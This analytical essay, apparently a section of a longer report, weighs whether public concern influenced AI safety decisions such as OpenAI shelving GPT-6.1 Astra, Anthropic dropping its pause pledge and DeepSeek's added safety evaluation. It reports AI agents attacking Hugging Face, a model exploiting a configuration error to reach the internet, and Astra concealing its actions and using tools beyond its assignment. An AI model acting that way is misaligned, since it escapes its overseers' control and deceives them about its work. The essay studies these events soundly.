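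The April episode may have influenced OpenAI's release decisions even after the rollback. OpenAI promised afterward to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when other measurements looked good. Sixteen months later, it held back a model partly because of deception.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

That decision followed a summer of incidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some for its Astra model, to improve isolation and monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cited the attack and early evidence that Astra might meet the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The company's president called it a "generational leap,"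 according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

More incidents became public in September. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) lists breaches of an Australian health statistics site and US government websites, as well as a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users. On September 20, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again, this time until October 1. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access.

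On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed it later that day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's developer conference and a meeting between AI executives and President Trump were both the next day (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

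OpenAI said it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did poorly on two tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes the Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, and reports that the model hid what it had or hadn't done during a task and used outside tools beyond its assignment without asking permission. *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026), a Chinese business report, adds that the model did worse than earlier versions on both tests. Jain described a trade-off in training between a lazy agent that stops at every obstacle and one that never stops and exceeds its instructions.

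Public concern could have influenced how OpenAI's leaders used these results. The company's *Preparedness Framework* lets them override its safety advisers, which gives them some discretion over launches. Executives who had spent a month answering questions about rogue agents would have found it awkward to launch a model that was more likely to go rogue, particularly just before a meeting at the White House.

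Some market pressure favored a launch. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic, and that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of model safety. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same day that OpenAI shelved Astra 6.1. Since both companies faced the same anxious public, they presumably made opposite decisions because their models had performed differently in testing.

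The test results are the strongest rival explanation, and OpenAI had rules for acting on them before the September headlines. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra described a test for misaligned behavior that could block a model even from internal use. Jackson reports that OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which also favors this explanation. Americans were not noticeably calmer about AI by then, so the most likely reason for the different decision is that the model had improved.

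The well-known polls came too late to influence the shelving. The Quinnipiac University Poll on human survival appeared two days after it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) appeared ten days after it and reported that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. OpenAI could still have learned of the public mood from the news.

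Several other causes could have added to the pressure:

- Government: in June, officials had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let them approve access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.
- Law: OpenAI had published a governance framework that ties its safety practices to Californian and European requirements.
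- Staff: Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes the head of an AI safety nonprofit, who argued that more researchers would have left without the August pause.

Public concern may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve the model, but the failed tests would have been enough to explain it. No document or testimony shows that OpenAI would have launched the model if the public had been less concerned at the time. A record of its leaders' discussion could settle the question, especially if it showed whether anyone argued for launching.

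### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic weakened its safety rules while the public remained worried. In September 2023, it published a safety framework that committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. On February 24, 2026, it replaced the framework with a version that dropped the promise to pause even if competitors did not. Anthropic would now consider a delay mainly if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

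Anthropic gave competition as a central reason. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped while less careful developers carried on. The company also said that the science of measuring dangerous abilities was less clear than it had hoped, and that the federal government had made little progress on AI safety while prioritizing growth.

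The change went against public opinion, since most Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly. The later AP-NORC poll suggests that the public also disagrees with the reasoning behind it. Ortutay and Sanders report that just under half of adults thought it highly important for the government to compete with China, while far more wanted it to keep AI under human control.

Public concern could have influenced the change only indirectly. Anthropic had hoped that governments would eventually impose similar rules on everyone, which would have made its pledge much easier to keep. If voters' worries had led to a federal law by 2026, the company would have had less reason to drop the pledge, so in that sense the failure of electoral pressure contributed to the decision.

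Competition and the burden of keeping its safety pledge explain Anthropic's new framework better than its dispute with the Pentagon does. The dispute is the main alternative to Anthropic's own explanation because Hegseth and Amodei met on the day the new framework came out. But a company doesn't usually rewrite its central safety policy in a few days, and Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand that week, which would be odd if it had dropped the pledge to please him.

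The replacement also required more disclosure, including regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. According to Axios, Anthropic maintained in August 2026 that its most capable models didn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic became more open about risks while keeping more freedom to continue despite them, and a transparency index would record only the greater openness.

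No evidence supports the claim that public concern changed Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge. Customers didn't seem to punish Anthropic for it either. Four days later, the boycott of ChatGPT was bringing it new users. People were rewarding a refusal they could understand from a headline, and probably few of them knew that Anthropic had changed a technical policy the same week.

### What DeepSeek's reviewers asked for

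DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason step by step, in January 2025. The accompanying paper contained very little about safety. The company submitted a version to the journal Nature in February, and eight experts reviewed it. Nature accepted the paper in July and published it on September 17, with the reviewers' comments and DeepSeek's replies.

DeepSeek's disclosure about R1's safety testing has an unusually clear cause. Reviewers pointed out that the paper lacked this information, and DeepSeek added an account of how it had evaluated R1 and how the model compared with competitors. The reviewers also asked for clearer details about the training data and fewer descriptions that made the model sound human.

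The added evaluation covers harmful answers, discrimination and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek rated the safety of R1 alone as moderate, about the same as a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. It rated R1 as safer when a separate system filtered conversations, but people who download the model don't get this filter and would have to add their own. The evaluation doesn't include results from DeepSeek's reported tests for more dangerous abilities.

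The Chinese public had no visible part in this, though foreign concern might have had a small one. Italy had blocked DeepSeek's app over privacy in January 2025, researchers at the technology company Cisco had reported that R1 resisted none of 50 harmful prompts, and the reviewers may have known about both. But reviewers ordinarily ask how a product was tested, so public alarm isn't needed to explain their request.

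No evidence supports the claim that public concern caused DeepSeek's disclosure. DeepSeek probably wanted the prestige of a paper in Nature, and the journal's reviewers knew what information to request. A government could use similar leverage by requiring expert review before it buys a model, whether or not its voters are worried.

### Visible harms and technical risks

The table compares the decisions. "Speed" is measured from the lawsuit, launch or removal that set off the pressure, except in the last three rows.

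| Decision | Kind of harm | Visible to users? | Channel | Speed | Depth of change | Effect of public concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | Suicide, dependence | Yes | Electoral pressure, with lawsuits | 12 months | Large: minors lose the main feature | Supported |
| OpenAI adds parental controls | Suicide | Yes | Electoral pressure, with lawsuits | 34 days | Moderate: new controls on the same product | Supported |
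| OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o update | Flattery, bad advice | Yes | Market reputation | 3 days | Moderate: a rollback and a new launch rule | Supported |
| OpenAI restores GPT-4o | Dependence | Partly | Market reputation | 1 day to a promise | Moderate: the model returns for paying users | Supported, but against safety |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception, exceeding instructions | Not before release | Unclear | Before launch | Moderate: a successor follows in November | Possible |
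| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Catastrophe | No | None | Not reversed by December | Large: a weaker limit, but more disclosure | Unsupported |
| DeepSeek adds a safety evaluation | Harmful answers, jailbreaks | Partly | None: journal reviewers | 5 months of review | Small: an addition to a paper | Unsupported |

The results mostly fit the hypothesis. All three decisions in which public concern clearly made a product safer involved harms that users could see, and two followed the deaths of teenagers whose names and faces were in the news. Where only the developer could measure the danger, the evidence for public influence is weak or absent. DeepSeek fits less well, because users can see a harmful answer, yet the public doesn't seem to have prompted the disclosure.

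Visibility may matter less than the legal risk and smaller commercial sacrifice that come with it. A grieving family can sue, but it would be hard for anyone to sue Anthropic on the grounds that a future model might be more dangerous without a pledge to pause. Protecting teenagers also requires a relatively small commercial sacrifice. Character.AI gave up a feature for less than a tenth of its users, while a frontier developer that paused training could lose its position in the market.

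Job losses help separate these explanations. The victims are easy to identify, as with the quality supervisor in Hangzhou, and the worry is widespread. Yet none of the decisions above protected workers by limiting what a model could do. Any developer that did so would give up much of what its business customers pay for, and dismissed workers usually have a claim against their employer rather than the company that built the model. Visible harm to identifiable people therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make developers limit a model when the remedy is expensive and they aren't liable.

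An accident can also draw public attention to a technical risk. Before July 2026, few people had reason to think about how OpenAI isolated its agents during tests. Then the agents attacked a company that people could name, and OpenAI paused training and expanded its monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing cost during development at 20%, a much larger safety investment than parental controls. But the attack also showed OpenAI's engineers that their isolation had failed, which gave them good reason to fix it even if nobody outside the company had complained.

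A harder test of the hypothesis would be a case in which a developer discovered a serious danger that had not yet hurt anyone and published the finding. If voters, customers or officials then made the developer change a release, public concern would have influenced the decision without a visible victim. The GPT-6.1 Astra case is not such a test, because OpenAI had already decided to hold the model back when the public heard about it.

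### How famous cases mislead

All of these decisions are well known, which probably makes public concern look more powerful than it is. Journalists are more likely to report that a company gave way than that it carried on as before. Suppose that the public objects to 100 decisions and developers change 20 of them. If the press covers 80% of the changes and 10% of the refusals (all invented figures), a researcher who relies on news coverage will find 16 changes and 8 refusals:

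apparent success rate = 16 / (16 + 8) ≈ 67%

The true rate is 20%. The cases above include Anthropic's pledge as a counterexample, but the pledge was also famous. They leave out every feature that a developer launched despite complaints too minor to make the news.

Relying on well-known cases also favors the hypothesis about visible harms. Lawsuits and hearings produce dated documents and public testimony, so a researcher can show that concern about teenagers mattered. If an engineer delayed a model because she feared a public scandal over a biological weapons test, no outsider would know, and the decision would not appear in the table. Some of the apparent difference between visible and technical risks may therefore result from differences in the available public evidence.

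The selection is also narrow. Four of the seven decisions were OpenAI's, partly because it has the most popular chatbot and attracts the most coverage. Only one was Chinese, and it concerned a scientific paper rather than a product. China's rules on companion chatbots affected products used by far more people, but the companies left much less evidence of how they decided.

A fairer sample would start with decisions rather than controversies. Researchers could list every major model that the leading developers released or publicly delayed in a given year, then look for evidence of public concern that preceded each decision. They could record the harm, the cost of a remedy and the developer's legal exposure before checking whether the developer changed anything. The list would still miss secret delays, but it would include the many ordinary launches that happened while most Americans told pollsters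 that AI was moving too fast.
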